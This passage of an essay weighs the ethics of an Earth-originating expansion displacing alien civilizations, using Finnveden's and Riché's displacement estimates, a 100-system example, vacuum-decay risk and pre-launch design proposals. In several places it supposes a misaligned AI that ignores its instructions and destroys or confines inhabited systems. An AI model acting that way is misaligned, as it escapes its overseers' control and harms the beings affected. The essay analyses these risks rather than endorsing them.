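All three expanders could still confine the inhabitants by settling every star around them. They could also prevent new civilizations from arising by using planets where only microbes live. In the earlier example, sparing all such planets meant giving up a tenth of the galaxy, which is much more to ask of people than asking one person in 1,000 to give up one star. Whether an expander kills the inhabitants depends heavily on its values, but even one with fairly kind values might confine them and prevent new civilizations.

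### If somebody else would have taken the region

If an AI from Earth didn't take a region, another expanding civilization might. In that case, the AI would displace that civilization, but the region would be occupied either way.

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) estimates how much displacement to expect. The observable universe has roughly 10²² stars. If one civilization arose for every 10¹⁰ stars, there would be a trillion of them, and one would almost certainly have settled our galaxy by now. If one arose for every 10²⁰ stars, there would be about 100, few enough that none might have reached us. One for every 10³⁰ stars would also explain why none has, but a very large universe would then contain only one ten-billionth as many copies of our civilization as it would with one for every 10²⁰. The self-indication assumption, which Grace also used, therefore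 strongly favours one for every 10²⁰.

Finnveden then simulated civilizations that appear at random, spread at 80 per cent of the speed of light and keep whatever they reach first. On average, an expansion from Earth gets about 5 per cent of the space it could reach, because others have already taken the rest. If Earth had sent nobody, others would eventually have taken 64 per cent of Earth's share, and the rest would have stayed empty. Under different assumptions about planets and travel, the 64 per cent figure ranges from about 50 to 80 per cent.

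In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Riché (2025) treats 64 per cent as a conservative estimate and prefers 84 per cent. Riché got the higher figure by measuring areas on graphs from Tristan Cook's model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Allowing for stars that would burn out before other civilizations arrived lowers this figure to about 79 per cent. The estimate could also be too low, because another species on Earth might evolve and expand if humanity died out.

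These percentages depend on evidential decision theory, which is disputed. Under this theory, a choice matters both for what it causes and for what it reveals about others, such as exact copies of us in distant parts of the universe, who will choose as we do. Our choice then matters more if civilizations are common, because more copies are making it. Under causal decision theory, where only what a choice causes matters, the share that others would take is probably below 1 per cent on Finnveden's starting assumptions and below 50 per cent on Cook's. Finnveden deliberately started from a very low estimate for the origin of life, one per 10¹⁰⁰ planets.

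The average share of our region that other civilizations would take can be low even if they would take most of it in the cases that matter here. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that we are alone and a 1 per cent chance that others would take 64 per cent of our region. The average share is only 0.64 per cent, but an AI could harm existing civilizations only in the second case, where the share is 64 per cent. This wouldn't hold if civilizations were common but almost none of them expanded, because an AI from Earth could then find many civilizations to harm and few competing with it for territory.

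### A region with 100 inhabited systems

Finnveden writes the value of an expansion from Earth as

sp(v − qa)

where s is the volume it would take and p is the chance that life from Earth survives long enough to take it. The value of each unit of volume is v in the hands of Earth's successors and a in the hands of aliens, and q is the share that aliens would otherwise have taken.

Suppose a region has 100 inhabited systems and rivals would have reached half of them, so q is 0.5. The table shows how many systems survive.

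| Who expands from Earth | If rivals spare none | If rivals spare half | If rivals spare all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| A misaligned AI that spares none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Settlers who spare 80 per cent | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| An AI that spares all | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The misaligned AI is responsible for the loss of 50 systems if its rivals are as destructive as it is, and 100 if they would have spared everyone. The settlers destroy 20 systems whatever their rivals are like. Compared with staying at home, their expansion leads to 30 fewer systems being lost if the rivals are the worst kind, and 20 more if the rivals are harmless.

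Riché's other main hypothesis is that civilizations produce roughly similar value with the same resources. *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, from the same series, starts from the principle that we should assume this unless humanity is strongly abnormal. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes writers who disagree about whether humanity is abnormal. Brian Tomasik suspects that humans are unusually compassionate. Anthony DiGiovanni notes that people have extended moral concern to strangers and partly to animals, but also cites genocides and the growth of factory farming. With only one civilization to study, we can't tell how typical humans are. The other civilizations might also be misaligned AIs that have replaced their makers.

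The example leaves out when the rivals would arrive. Riché guesses that this might be anywhere from almost immediately to 40 billion years or more after an expansion from Earth. If a civilization would have lasted a million years and the rivals were a billion years away, it would have lived out its whole history before they came, so their eventual arrival would not excuse an AI that killed it. Other civilizations could also have come and gone before the rivals arrived. Displacement therefore offsets the loss of the region's distant future much better than it offsets the killing of people alive when the AI arrives.

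### Disasters that a settled galaxy makes possible

Peaceful expansion could still endanger everyone. Settling other stars protects a civilization from disasters that would destroy only one planet, such as the artificial black hole that Turchin mentions. But it does not protect against vacuum decay, and it adds people who might cause it. JordanStone has the same worry about independent actors, which applies to settlers from one planet as well as to rival civilizations.

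Good governance could reduce the danger. In the earlier example of 1,000 civilizations, a disaster within 30 million years was about 95 per cent likely. If governance made each civilization 1,000 times less likely to cause one, the chance would fall to about 0.3 per cent. But a government on the far side of the galaxy would hear of a dangerous experiment tens of thousands of years too late, so every system would need its own inspectors. An AI with reliable copies might manage this more easily than human settlers, though every copy could share the same mistake about physics. The inspectors would also have to supervise any natives who could carry out the experiment. Even a universalist expander might therefore confine the natives for everyone's safety, including their own.

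*How to End the Time of Perils* proposes sending life now, in stasis, to all of the roughly 10 million galaxy clusters we can still reach. The life would wake in about 100 billion years, when the clusters will be too far apart for even light to travel between them. A disaster in one cluster could not then spread to another, so everything would end only if each of the 10 million civilizations caused its own disaster. If each had a 99 per cent chance of doing so, about 100,000 would survive.

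This would not prevent a disaster during the wait. The proposal also involves taking stars apart into Jupiter-sized planets, so that they don't burn for 100 billion years before anyone uses them. Although the plan is meant to protect life, any civilization living around those stars would lose its sun.

### Choices made before the launch

People on Earth can still influence whether an expansion begins, who controls it and what it aims for. But Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that some values or distributions of power may become effectively permanent within our lifetimes. If that happened before anyone had decided how to treat other civilizations, an AI might have no policy for treating them in any galaxy it reached.

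Designers of an aligned AI could make it protect inhabited systems, leave them room to grow and avoid planets with microbes. They could also have it study a region before using it, since even a long delay would put very few galaxies out of range. None of this would help if the AI were misaligned and ignored its instructions.

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* suggests a "Plan B" for that case. Engineers would give early AI systems an active preference against colonizing space, which people could remove later if the systems proved willing to accept correction. In the example above, a misaligned AI that stayed home would leave between 50 and 100 systems standing instead of none. The preference would have to outweigh everything the AI could gain from other stars, and engineers don't yet know how to guarantee that. It would also need to cover weapons and messages,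 because an AI could harm its neighbours without settling anywhere.

Even a cooperative AI would find it hard to correct mistakes after launching its probes. If it discovered an error 1,000 years after sending them out at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a correction sent at light speed would take another 99,000 years to catch them. By then they would have travelled roughly the width of the galaxy. The probes would also have to be built to receive such a message and act on it.

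A decision made on Earth might be evidence about how distant rivals will act, even though it can't cause them to be kinder. Turchin suggests that if aliens reason as we do, our decision not to kill them may mean that they also decide not to endanger us. Riché similarly thinks that our choices are probably correlated with those of whoever shapes other expanding civilizations, even if they aren't our exact copies. If so, there is reason to be wary of excusing a ruthless AI on the grounds that rivals would have taken the region anyway. If the rivals' choices match ours, either everyone destroys the region's inhabitants or everyone spares them. In the example, the difference between those outcomes is 100 systems, not 50.
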